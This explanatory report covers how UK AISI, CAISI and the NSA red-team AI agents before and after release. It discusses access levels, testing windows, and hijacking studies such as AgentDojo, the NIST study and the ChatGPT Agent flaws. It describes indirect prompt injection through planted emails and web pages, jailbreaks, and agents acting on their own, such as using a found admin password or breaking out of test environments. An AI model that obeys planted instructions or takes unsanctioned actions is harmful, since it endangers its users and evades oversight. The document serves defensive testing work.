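# Joint government and developer red-teaming of AI agents, and how far it can reduce cyberattacks

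## AI agents, red-teaming and the government bodies that test

In joint red-teaming of AI agents, a company that builds advanced AI models lets government specialists attack and measure them. Much of this is pre-deployment testing, done before the company releases a model to the public. Two bodies have done most of this work since 2024: the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI, a centre inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for measurement and technical standards. They test for several dangers, including help with biological and chemical weapons. Cyberattacks are the danger most closely tied to agents, because an agent can carry out an attack as well as explain one.

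Red-teaming is meant to find weaknesses that the developer can then fix, leaving attackers with fewer openings. Whether this reduces the number of attacks depends on who the attackers are, what means they use, and what the testers examined.

### From chatbot to agent

An AI agent is a model connected to tools, such as a browser or a program that runs code, which carries out a task over many steps with little supervision. A chatbot, by contrast, produces text and leaves a person to decide what to do with it. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a public call for evidence, describes an agent as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding", the software that equips the model with tools and lets it choose and take actions.

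A programmer might give a coding agent a terminal (a window for typing commands to a computer), access to the web and the programmer's own login, then ask it to find out why a shop's checkout page crashes and fix the fault. The scaffolding sends the model this request and a list of the available tools. The model replies with a command, perhaps to run the site's tests. The scaffolding runs the command and returns the error message to the model, which then writes its next command, such as one to open a file, search the web for the error, change a line or run the tests again. This loop can go on for hundreds of steps until the model reports that the job is finished. The programmer may approve every step or look only at the result.

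The agent's commands take effect at once, whereas a chatbot's mistake does no damage until somebody acts on it. NIST limited its call for evidence to agents that can make persistent changes outside themselves. Using the programmer's login increases the risk, because other computers treat the agent's actions as the programmer's. The model is also vulnerable because it receives the programmer's request, error messages and the text of web pages as one stream of words, and has to work out which words are instructions and which are only information.

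### Three ways an agent comes to attack

An outsider can take over someone else's agent even if the user does nothing wrong. Suppose the coding agent searches the web for its error message and opens a page where a stranger has planted an instruction to send the programmer's passwords to an outside address. If the agent complies, the stranger has hijacked it. Agent hijacking is also called indirect prompt injection, because the attacker puts the instruction in something the agent reads instead of giving it to the agent directly.

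In the second scenario, the user is the attacker. Someone with an ordinary subscription tells the same coding agent to break into a company's servers and copy the customer records. Developers use several safeguards to try to prevent this. They train the model to refuse such requests, and they may add a cyber classifier, a separate filter that checks prompts or outputs and blocks those that appear to serve a cyberattack. They also monitor accounts for suspicious patterns and can limit access to their most capable models. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model do what its safeguards should prevent, and a universal jailbreak works across many requests. An open-weight model is one whose parameters the developer has published. A user can avoid most of these measures by running such a model privately and removing its safeguards.

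Safeguards are harder to design because defenders ask for much the same things as attackers. A company's own security staff may also want an agent to look for a way into its servers, and a classifier can judge only the wording of the request. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) works on this problem. Its publication *Our Research Agenda* mentions datasets of cyber prompts that are harmful or harmless "on balance", which developers could use to decide what their models should refuse.

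An agent may also attack without being told to. For example, the coding agent working on the checkout page might lack permission to read a database, find an administrator's password in an old file and use it to get in. This is an unsanctioned action, a harmful step that neither the operator nor an attacker ordered. The user's request was innocent and nobody planted instructions for the agent, so a classifier that looks for malicious requests has nothing to detect. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the British parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, refers to recent incidents of this kind, in which agents broke out of test environments and entered government systems.

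NIST divides the field in a similar way. Its call for evidence on the security of agents covers hostile data, such as indirect prompt injection, models with deliberately placed backdoors, and uncompromised models that pursue the wrong objective. NIST told respondents not to comment on the misuse of agents for cyberattacks, which it handles in separate guidance for developers. The separation makes sense because developers have a stronger commercial reason to fix agents that strangers can hijack, since that fault puts their own customers at risk. When a malicious user directs an agent at a victim, the victim may have no dealings with the developer.

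### What testers do when they red-team

Red-teaming means attacking a system, with its owner's consent, to find failures before real attackers do. The term comes from military exercises in which a red team plays the enemy. People who work on AI use it loosely for at least three activities, each done to answer a different question.

One aim of red-teaming is to measure what a model can do without its safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which describes the institute's methods before it changed its name, lists breaking safeguards as one way to find a model's real abilities, along with extra training, better prompts and better scaffolding. If the safeguards stayed in place, testers could mistake a refusal for an inability. The institute often uses "capture the flag" tasks, in which testers hide a piece of text, the flag, in a target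 computer and the agent has to find it. Because the agent either produces the flag or doesn't, a program can score the task. Testing a coding agent this way would mean giving it a terminal and a practice server to break into, and recording how far it gets.

To test whether the safeguards hold, testers leave the refusals and classifiers switched on and act as malicious users, trying one jailbreak after another. They want to know whether any jailbreak succeeds, how much work it takes, and whether the same one also works for many other requests.

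The remaining activity is testing whether an outsider can take over the agent. The testers play this outsider, who has no account and cannot message the agent directly. They control only a web page, email or file that the agent will come across during an ordinary task. The attack succeeds if the agent carries out the outsider's task.

Much of this testing can run automatically, but testing both capabilities and safeguards also requires human experts. AI Security Institute staff describe two approaches. In one, the expert takes the model through the defined steps of a particular scenario, such as a specific crime. In the other, the expert starts with a broad goal ("make a lot of money" is the institute's example) and explores how far the model can get. The institute finds that expert testing gives a deeper view than automated tests, but it takes so much labour that experts can usually run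 each scenario only once.

The usual measure for attacks on safeguards and on other people's agents is the attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks that achieve the attacker's goal. If 5 out of 100 planted web pages take over the coding agent, the rate is 5%. An attacker can often try again, so a success rate means little without the number of attempts it allows. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With *p* at 5% and 20 attempts, that chance is about 64%. Real attempts are seldom independent, since a model that ignores one planted instruction will probably ignore similar ones, so the true figure may well be lower.

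Capability tests help show how much a broken safeguard matters, since it matters much more on a model that can find its way through a company's network than on one that cannot. They also give some idea of how much damage an agent could do if it attacked unprompted. But neither capability tests nor jailbreak success rates show how often an agent would do so. To learn that, testers have to give the agent ordinary work, leave a forbidden shortcut within reach, and watch whether the agent takes it.

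### The two government bodies

Britain set up the AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, in November 2023. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* described it as the first state-backed organisation focused on advanced AI safety in the public interest, and said it would examine and test new types of AI. The institute describes its mission as giving governments "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI", and it also develops and tests ways to reduce those risks. Kanishka Narayan (2026) said in a speech as minister for AI, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, that it had over a hundred technical experts.

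Two of the AI Security Institute's research areas closely match the scenarios. "Cyber misuse" covers people who use AI for malicious activity on computer systems, and "autonomous systems" includes AI that takes harmful action without meaningful human oversight. By the time it published its research agenda, the institute had built more than 80 automated cyber tests and was drawing on the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber defence authority, to decide which attacks to worry about. It describes itself as an independent technical partner that tells AI companies about worrying capabilities and weak safeguards.

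The UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. Peter Kyle (2025), then technology secretary, told a parliamentary committee in a letter that the new name better reflected a focus on risks with security implications, and listed chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced that the change would include a new team on criminal misuse, in partnership with the Home Office. The institute moved to the Cabinet Office when the prime minister broke up the science and technology ministry in July 2026 (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026).

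The American centre began as the US AI Safety Institute and dropped "safety" from its name less than four months after its British counterpart did. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), dated 3 June, announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Lutnick's reasons were more political than Kyle's. He said that "censorship and regulations" had for too long operated "under the guise of national security", and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. CAISI's mandate still included testing for national security risks.

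In autumn 2026 the centre changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), probably because of an executive order that President Trump signed on 29 September. The order required federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI, but left the technology's legal definition unchanged (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). Agencies have followed the order unevenly, and both terms were in use on official websites (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*).

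NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the renamed centre's tasks in almost the same words as in June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". The centre is to be industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing commercial systems. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign adversaries' systems, including possible backdoors, and represents American interests against what the administration considers burdensome regulation abroad. Unlike the British research agenda, the list does not specifically mention agents that attack without being told to, although CAISI's call for evidence on agent security covers them.

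### Why a standards agency does this work

NIST develops measurements and standards that companies mostly adopt by choice. It is not a regulator and cannot grant or refuse a licence to release a model. The statutes that NIST cites for its work on agents concern research into measurement and best practices for AI, including robustness to adversarial attacks, and helping industry to improve the quality of its products. Red-teaming fits that description because laboratories need to agree on how to count successful attacks, and helping them agree is a standards agency's job. Without a shared method, two laboratories can report different attack success rates for the same agent because one counted every attempt and the other every target.

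No US agency licenses new AI models. Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a voluntary route for developers to give the government early access to their most capable models, and states that nothing in that part of the order authorises a mandatory licence or clearance for new models. The order also places some of the most sensitive cyber work outside CAISI. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence service, uses classified tests to decide which models are capable enough to fall under the scheme. CAISI works with the NSA through a taskforce on AI and national security, which also includes experts from the defence, energy and homeland security departments, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*.

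Developers may also disclose more to a body that has no power over releases. A developer that shows a serious weakness to a licensing authority risks a delayed launch, while showing it to CAISI carries no such formal risk. But CAISI cannot insist on seeing anything, so for now it can test only what each developer agrees to share. UK AISI is in the same position. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that it has no legal power to make companies share their models and depends on their goodwill. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee counts this among the gaps in British law.

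## How a joint test is arranged

Neither CAISI nor UK AISI can require a developer to share an unreleased model, so a joint test of one starts with the developer agreeing to give access. How much the testers can learn depends on which version of the model they receive, whether its safeguards are on, what the developer tells them about those safeguards and how many days they have. Since June 2026, the United States has had a second route, centred on the NSA, with its own rules on access and secrecy.

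### The agreements

In August 2024, the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, signed memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. Such memoranda record what the parties intend to do together and are usually not legally enforceable. The institute was to receive new models from both companies before and after their public release, as Waters reports in *NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute Announces Research Collaboration with Anthropic and OpenAI*. It would study the models' capabilities and risks, and work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the companies.

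CAISI later renegotiated both memoranda, and on 5 May 2026 it announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* explains the renegotiation only in general terms, saying that the older agreements now reflect the commerce secretary's directives and America's AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's AI strategy. A spokesperson quoted in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* called the OpenAI and Anthropic partnerships "ongoing". The agreements provide for evaluation before release, assessment afterwards and joint research.

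By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models that developers had not yet released. The arrangement is therefore in regular use. But NIST does not break the total down by developer or by whether the test came before or after release, so it is hard to tell how often CAISI saw a model early enough for the developer to fix it.

Britain started earlier, with UK AISI testing models before deployment by February 2024. That April, it agreed with the American institute to test models jointly, share access to them and exchange staff. UK AISI has made its arrangements with companies one at a time. Its blog describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary collaboration. It signed a research memorandum with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and announced a partnership with Microsoft on 5 May 2026, the same day that CAISI announced its own Microsoft agreement.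 UK AISI's partnership with Microsoft covers tests of high-risk capabilities and safeguards, and research on how society can withstand the effects of AI.

### The joint tests of 2024 and the international exercise

The two institutes first put their agreement into practice in late 2024, when they jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. UK AISI published an account of the test on 19 November, and an account of the institutes' joint test of OpenAI's o1 followed on 18 December. These tests set a pattern in which specialists from two governments examine a company's model before its public release, then publish a report that names the model. Each institute can also check the other's results, which is useful because small differences in prompts or scaffolding can change what an agent achieves.

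The partnership continued after the change of administration in Washington and the renaming of both institutes. In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI published a joint preliminary assessment of the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. Unlike the 2024 tests, it mainly compared the model with American ones.

Larger groups of countries have also tested agents together. UK AISI reported on an international testing exercise in July 2025 that covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity threats. Its stated purpose was to improve the methods for evaluating agents. Shared methods matter even more when countries test together, because an agent may behave differently in another language, or one country's team may allow it more steps than another's.

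This kind of exercise probably gives a developer less to fix than a private test of its next model would. It is valuable because later tests can use the agreed methods. Government institutes work on shared methods through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which has continued to discuss best practice and open questions, most recently in Seoul in July 2026.

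### The model that testers receive

Developers change a model until shortly before release, so the version that testers receive may differ slightly from the one that reaches the public. UK AISI describes one of the models in its alignment tests of late 2025 as a "pre-release snapshot" of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, meaning a copy from one point in its development. Testing an early snapshot leaves the developer more time to fix what the testers find, but reveals less about the product that customers will use. If testing waits for a later snapshot, the launch date may be close and a serious fault may be expensive to fix.

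The results depend just as much on whether the model's safeguards are on. According to NIST, developers "frequently" give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards so that it can thoroughly evaluate national security capabilities and risks. But testing these models cannot show whether the public version's safeguards hold. A full test needs both versions from the developer, and since NIST says only "frequently", some tests may not have had both.

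CAISI's agreements also support testing in classified environments. Specialists from other parts of government may take part, and they regularly give feedback through CAISI's national security taskforce. In a classified setting, testers can use secret knowledge of how hostile states attack computer networks, which they could not use in an ordinary test. But the developer may then learn that its agent did something dangerous without learning exactly what it did.

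Testers also need to know something about how the safeguards work. Otherwise they have to find out by trial and error whether a refusal came from the model or from a cyber classifier in front of it. UK AISI has in some cases gone further and red-teamed the internal monitors that leading AI companies use to watch their own agents. NIST does not say how much CAISI learns about the design of safeguards.

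### What each level of access reveals

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) gives these differences a common vocabulary, drawn from published evaluation reports, earlier research and discussions with experts. It starts with how much of the model's inner workings a tester can see or change.

| Access to the model | What testers can do | What this helps them detect |
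|---|---|---|
| None before release | Use the commercial product, with its safeguards and usage limits | Problems in the released product, once users are already exposed to them |
| Black-box | Send prompts and read outputs, sometimes including the model's written reasoning; possibly use a version without refusal training or with classifiers off | Dangerous capabilities and jailbreaks that appear in the outputs they sample |
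| Grey-box | See some internal values, such as the probability of each next word; train the model further on their own data; see how classifiers respond | Capabilities that ordinary prompts leave hidden, with more exact estimates of how strong they are |
| White-box | Inspect and alter the model's internal states, control how further training works, and examine the classifiers directly | Hidden behaviour and weaknesses that prompts alone can miss entirely |

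Access to a model with its safeguards removed still counts as black-box access in this scheme, because the testers only see what goes in and what comes out. NIST's statement about reduced safeguards therefore establishes that CAISI has black-box access to models with fewer safeguards than usual, but not that it can look inside the models or retrain them.

The main weakness of black-box testing is that testers can try only a tiny part of what users might type. Suppose an unprotected model produces a working attack program in one of every 1,000 independent attempts at a task. Testers who make 100 attempts will see no success about 90% of the time, since 0.999^100 is roughly 0.90. They may then wrongly report that the model cannot do the task, when an attacker with patience and a large budget could still get the program.

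With grey-box access, testers can read the probabilities that the model assigns to possible next words and use them to estimate how likely a given answer is, even if it never appears in the sample. This works best for short answers. An agent's route through a company's network may take hundreds of commands, and so many routes would succeed that the probability of any one of them is a poor guide to the agent's overall chance of success. Further training is likely to be more useful for agents. Testers can train the model on examples of a dangerous task to find out whether it has abilities that it doesn't show in response to ordinary prompts.

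With white-box access, testers can also look for a pattern in the model's internal states that corresponds to dishonesty, for example, or alter those states to see whether unwanted behaviour appears. Charnock and colleagues cite earlier experiments to support their claim that such methods uncover problems that prompting misses. They did not themselves compare several teams testing one model at different levels of access, so they give no estimate of how many extra faults a developer should expect testers to find.

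The scheme deals separately with what the developer tells the testers. A minimal disclosure about safeguards lists the measures in place and the known kinds of weakness. A fuller one adds the design of the filters, the thresholds at which they block a request, and their error rates. At the most open level, testers can work directly with the classifiers and see the data behind the model's refusals. Fuller disclosure makes a test harsher than most real attacks, because a criminal with a subscription doesn't know the thresholds. It also helps testers find weak points faster, and an attacker might eventually discover the same ones.

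Charnock and colleagues combine access and information into three levels. AL1, black-box access with minimal information, might be enough for a small update to an existing model. AL2, grey-box access with substantial information, suits the release of a model with much stronger capabilities. They reserve AL3, white-box access with comprehensive information, for cases such as a very large jump in capability or a release decision that depends on the test result.

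Developers have reasons to be cautious about giving testers deeper access. A malicious tester could use an unprotected model to mount a cyberattack, and a leaked report on a classifier's weak points would help attackers get past it. A model's internal values can also reveal trade secrets about how the company built it. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of these risks by keeping the model on their own servers, giving testers temporary accounts and logging their activity. Some tools for examining a model without exposing it still don't work well for very large computations. CAISI has a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy-preserving software, according to NIST's list of the centre's updates.

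### How long the testers have

UK AISI and Apollo Research, a private evaluation group, each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before Anthropic released it in 2025. Charnock and colleagues contrast this with the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, under which at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations.

In a few days, testers can run existing tests and try known jailbreaks, which will reveal obvious weaknesses. Even three weeks is usually too short to design new tests, build scaffolding suited to the model or repeat tests that failed for technical reasons. Short testing periods are a bigger problem for agents than for chatbots, because an agent can fail a task when a tool crashes or the scaffolding cuts off its output, and someone has to read the record to find out why. A short test is therefore more likely to underestimate an agent's abilities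 than to overestimate them, although a hasty tester can also mistake a lucky result for a reliable ability.

Deeper access can make up for some of the lost time. If testers can read probabilities directly, they need fewer samples for the same statistical confidence. Long documentation of the model's training helps much less if they have only four days to read it. One kind of access also doesn't replace another. Charnock and colleagues point out that a backdoor may be very hard to find from outputs alone, even for testers with the full training data.

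A longer test also has drawbacks for the developer. Staff have to support the testers for longer, the launch may slip, and the model may change so much during the test that the results no longer apply to it.

### The route through the NSA

Under Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, the NSA develops its classified cyber tests with the Treasury and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian government networks. If a model reaches the threshold, the NSA's director consults other officials before labelling it a "covered frontier model". The agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", according to the Federal Register.

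A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development counts as covered. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". They can also choose these partners together to help secure critical infrastructure such as power and water supplies. A hospital network, for example, might get the model early and use it to find security flaws in its own systems.

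The order counts the 30 days back from the model's release to trusted partners, although many summaries describe them as a period before public release. The release to partners may come well before the public launch, so the government's review could end while the developer is still changing the model. Thirty days is about as long as the European code's 20 business days, but it is a maximum, and a developer can offer less. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, a draft from May allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14.

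Critics dispute how voluntary the scheme is. Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, objected that a developer that declines to hand over a model still cannot decline the label. The NSA applies the label using a benchmark that, in his words, "you can't see or contest" (Breaking Defense, 2026). The objection is strongest for models already on the market, which the agency can test like any other customer. To measure an unreleased model, the NSA still needs the developer's cooperation or some other source of information.

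The secrecy causes problems even for a willing developer. WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's publication, points out that the order does not define "advanced cyber capabilities" and sets no deadline for the government to answer a developer's questions. A company planning a launch may not know whether the label applies, or why. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and judges whether a model meets it, with no outside expert in a position to catch mistakes. It recommends bringing in independent research centres that already do classified work for the government, and having NIST publish criteria for trusted partners, which the order lacks.

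The White House finished the framework for this scheme by its deadline at the start of August but did not publish it, so most public details come from unnamed people who attended the briefings. They told Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either term. Officials from several agencies would take part in the review, and the models would be kept in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them. The White House reportedly encouraged companies to submit versions as close to public release as possible. Testing a near-final version makes the results more relevant to the finished product but leaves less time to act on them.

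The framework leaves out open models, for which testing before release is hardest to replace. Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, nobody can recall the copies, so a test before release is the last chance to find a danger while the developer still controls the model. With a closed model, the developer can still add a filter or cut off an account later. CAISI can test open models after publication, as it has done with several Chinese ones.

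Companies invited to the August briefing could not photograph or scan the document, so they were working largely from memory. A month later, people familiar with the process still had no clear answer on whom a developer should contact, who would review a model, or which models counted, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026).

### CAISI and the security agencies

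Under the order, the NSA's director formally decides only which models are covered. NIST's director is one of several officials the agencies must consult when setting up the process, and the order does not mention CAISI. CAISI keeps its agreements with the five developers, its unclassified evaluations and its work on dangers outside cybersecurity, such as biological weapons.

In practice the two routes overlap. CAISI already tests unreleased models for cyber capabilities, can do so in classified settings, and brings in specialists from other agencies. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that the framework would probably mirror evaluations already under way. Officials have disagreed about who should do the testing. In May, Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026) relayed a report that the spy agencies and the Commerce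 Department were at odds over it. After the order, some officials complained that it gave a new group a job CAISI was already doing, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

The security agencies seem to be gaining influence. In August the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to all the models, but did not name the companies taking part (DiMolfetta, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, 2026). CAISI, meanwhile, has $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and no permanent director. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). Critics fear this will let politics affect the findings, while others hope it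 will bring the centre more influence and money.

VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, goes further and compares the NSA's scrutiny of unreleased models to a secret regulatory regime. VandeHei writes that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models" but does not name the models or a source. If the claim is right, developers face much firmer control than the order describes. VandeHei's view that only the NSA has the staff and skill to red-team the best models is harder to accept, since CAISI has done more than 40 evaluations. Officially, developers still take part by choice. That is also the official position on the broader pact between six companies and the White House, which Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, date to 29 September.

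### Who sees the results

Government testers normally report their findings to the developer first, because only the developer can fix the model. Other agencies may already know the findings of CAISI's tests, since their specialists can take part. With the NSA's classified benchmark, even the developer is not guaranteed to see the assessment.

The public sees less, and in the United States it probably sees less than it used to. In June 2026 administration officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on model reviews while agencies carried out the executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised by Gizmodo. The centre was to continue testing internally. A US senator wrote to ask about the reported pause (Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026)), and in November an Associated Press story carried by ABC News said the centre had stopped publishing its research.

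That description is too broad. The pause seems to have affected findings about American models, which developers hand over under the agreements. NIST's list of updates includes an assessment of GLM-5.3, a Chinese model released in August 2026, and a draft guide to measuring how much AI helps people carry out a task, which is open for comment until February 2027. The recent evaluations on the list that name a model or its maker concern Chinese products.

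UK AISI has continued to publish on those models. In spring 2026 it reported on the cyber capabilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and in September it described how OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations. For now, people outside government are more likely to get official test results on a leading American model from the UK government than from the US government.

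Sometimes the companies publish the details themselves. In September 2025, CAISI announced that its work with UK AISI had led OpenAI and Anthropic to make security improvements, including repairs to OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) did not describe the tests and referred readers to the companies' blogs. The companies therefore decided how much the public would learn about their own systems' failures.

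## Agents taken over by outsiders

A test of agent hijacking led OpenAI to repair ChatGPT Agent. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes hijacking as a new form of an old security problem that arises whenever a system does not clearly separate trusted instructions from untrusted data.

To hijack an agent, an attacker only needs to put text where the agent will read it. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) includes web pages, emails and database records among these places. Hijacking also takes little effort, because an attacker can plant the text once and mislead one agent after another, as *AgentCanary* (2026) notes.

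### How testers stage a hijacking

Many hijacking tests build on AgentDojo, an open-source framework from ETH Zurich. It tests agents in four simulated settings: an office workspace, a travel service, the messaging program Slack and a bank. Each test has an ordinary task for the agent, a goal for the attacker, a place where the attacker's text enters and an automatic check of what the agent did.

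In the workspace, for example, a user might ask the agent to find the time of a meeting. One email in the simulated inbox contains an instruction to forward a security code to an outside address. When the agent finishes, a program checks whether the code went to that address. If it did, the attack succeeded, even if the agent also found the meeting time and never mentioned the code to the user.

Testers usually also record whether the agent completed the user's task, because an agent that does nothing can't be hijacked. For its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the start-up Reflection AI tested eleven models on AgentDojo's tasks. Attacks on one of them, Nemotron 3 Ultra, succeeded only 1.2% of the time. That rate is low partly because Nemotron was inactive, as it completed just 61% of the tasks when there was no attack, while most of the other models completed more than 85%.

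### The NIST study of January 2025

CAISI published its hijacking study in January 2025, when it was still the US AI Safety Institute. It tested an agent running on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was then among the best models at resisting AgentDojo's standard attacks. Newer models have long since replaced it, but the study's two main comparisons are still useful for interpreting hijacking rates.

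The team first fixed bugs in AgentDojo and gave the attacker more harmful goals. In the new tests, the attacker tried to make the agent run an unknown program on the user's computer, send all the user's cloud files to a stranger, or email a suspicious link to everyone the user was due to meet that day. All three kinds of attack often worked.

AgentDojo's strongest standard attack hijacked the agent in 11% of cases. Red-teamers from CAISI and UK AISI then developed new attacks for this particular model using some of the workspace tasks, and the strongest succeeded 81% of the time on the tasks they had held back. The model was the same in both tests, so the whole difference comes from the attacks. The 11% rate measured how well the model withstood known attacks, and gave little indication of how it would withstand an attacker who studies it first.

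The testers tried the new attacks on tasks they had held back and found that the attacks did not depend on the examples used to write them. The attacks also worked in the travel, messaging and banking settings, so an attacker may not need to know much about where a victim uses the agent.

CAISI also compared single attacks with repeated ones. It chose five goals for the attacker, ranging from sending a harmless email to stealing files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. A single attempt succeeded 57% of the time on average. When the testers tried each attack 25 times, the average success rate rose to 80%, because a model can respond differently to the same input.

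That is a large increase, but smaller than it would be if every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success. An attacker with 25 attempts would then be practically certain to succeed at least once, but in about a fifth of cases all 25 failed. Some attacks were nearly sure to work eventually, while others seem to have had almost no chance however often the testers repeated them.

The averages also didn't show that some attacks do more harm than others. The agent often ran the malicious program, which is one of the most serious outcomes because the attacker can use that program to start further attacks. File theft succeeded less often, but CAISI argued that developers should still guard against it because of the damage it would do.

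### Fixed attacks and newer models

CAISI also ran hijacking tests on models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek and found them more vulnerable than leading American models, according to its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. Testers more easily tricked the DeepSeek models into sending phishing emails, running malware and handing over users' login details.

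This may no longer be true of DeepSeek's latest models. In the tests for the *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), none of the 949 attacks succeeded against DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, while 32.5% succeeded against GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. But Reflection did not test the leading closed American models, and it attacked every model with the same fixed message. It warns that a 0% result means only that none of these particular attacks succeeded.

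The fixed message hijacked Reflection's own model, Beam, in 3.1% of cases. The security company Gray Swan also attacked Beam with an automated red-teamer that could make up to 200 attempts at each scenario and change its approach as it went. Single attempts rarely worked, but the red-teamer eventually succeeded in most scenarios.

OpenAI has had the same problem with fixed tests. *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models have "saturated" the commonly used robustness tests, meaning that the tests no longer show much difference between them. OpenAI therefore trained another model to search for new attacks.

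### The flaws in ChatGPT Agent

Most hijacking tests use simulated accounts. In July 2025, CAISI instead tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that browses the web and carries out tasks for its user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), early access helped CAISI's team understand how the system was built, and the team then attacked the released version. The team included specialists in ordinary cybersecurity and agent security, and used ChatGPT Agent itself to help look for flaws.

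The team found two traditional software flaws. At first CAISI thought they were useless to an attacker because OpenAI's other security measures blocked their use. After further analysis, it found that it could bypass those measures by combining the flaws with an agent hijacking. The complete attack worked about half the time.

Under certain circumstances, a skilled attacker could have used this combination to remotely control the computer systems the agent could reach during that session. The attacker could also have impersonated the user on other websites the user had logged into. CAISI reported the attack immediately, and OpenAI fixed it within one business day.

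CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* attributes the early misjudgement to OpenAI's engineers, but OpenAI's account attributes it to CAISI. Either way, the case is a good argument for mixed teams. Software specialists working alone might well have dismissed the two flaws as harmless, and people who test only models would probably never have found them.

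The speed of the repair suggests that OpenAI closed a software flaw or added a barrier, since retraining a model to resist a type of hijacking normally takes longer than a day. OpenAI does not say which part of the attack it blocked, or whether anyone else had found the flaws before CAISI did. The repair removed a practical route into users' accounts, but it may have done little to make the agent better at resisting planted instructions in general.

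Government testers also found several hijacking attacks that got past the protections in Anthropic's Claude, as CyberScoop reports.

### The public competitions

A government team has only a few members, who may all think of similar attacks. Public competitions bring in many more people. Gray Swan tests models privately for developers and also runs such competitions on a website called the Arena, where participants win prize money for making AI models break their rules.

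The first large competition to attack AI agents ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Almost 2,000 people attacked 22 models in 44 scenarios, and more than 62,000 of their roughly 1.8 million attempts succeeded, according to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025). Every model broke every rule tested, at least for some attackers. UK AISI sponsored the competition with several developers and coordinated the judging with its American counterpart. AI systems judged the attempts first, and human experts were available to hear appeals.

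Participants could attack an agent directly, by messaging it as its user, or indirectly, by planting text for it to read. Direct attacks succeeded 5.7% of the time and indirect ones 27.1%. For actions that the agent's rules prohibited, the rates were 4.2% and 36.8%. In early 2025, outsiders were much more likely to succeed than malicious users, probably because developers had spent years training models to refuse bad requests from users and much less time training them to distrust documents.

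These rates count successes per user session, and one session can include many attempts, so they are higher than the 3.4% success rate per attempt.

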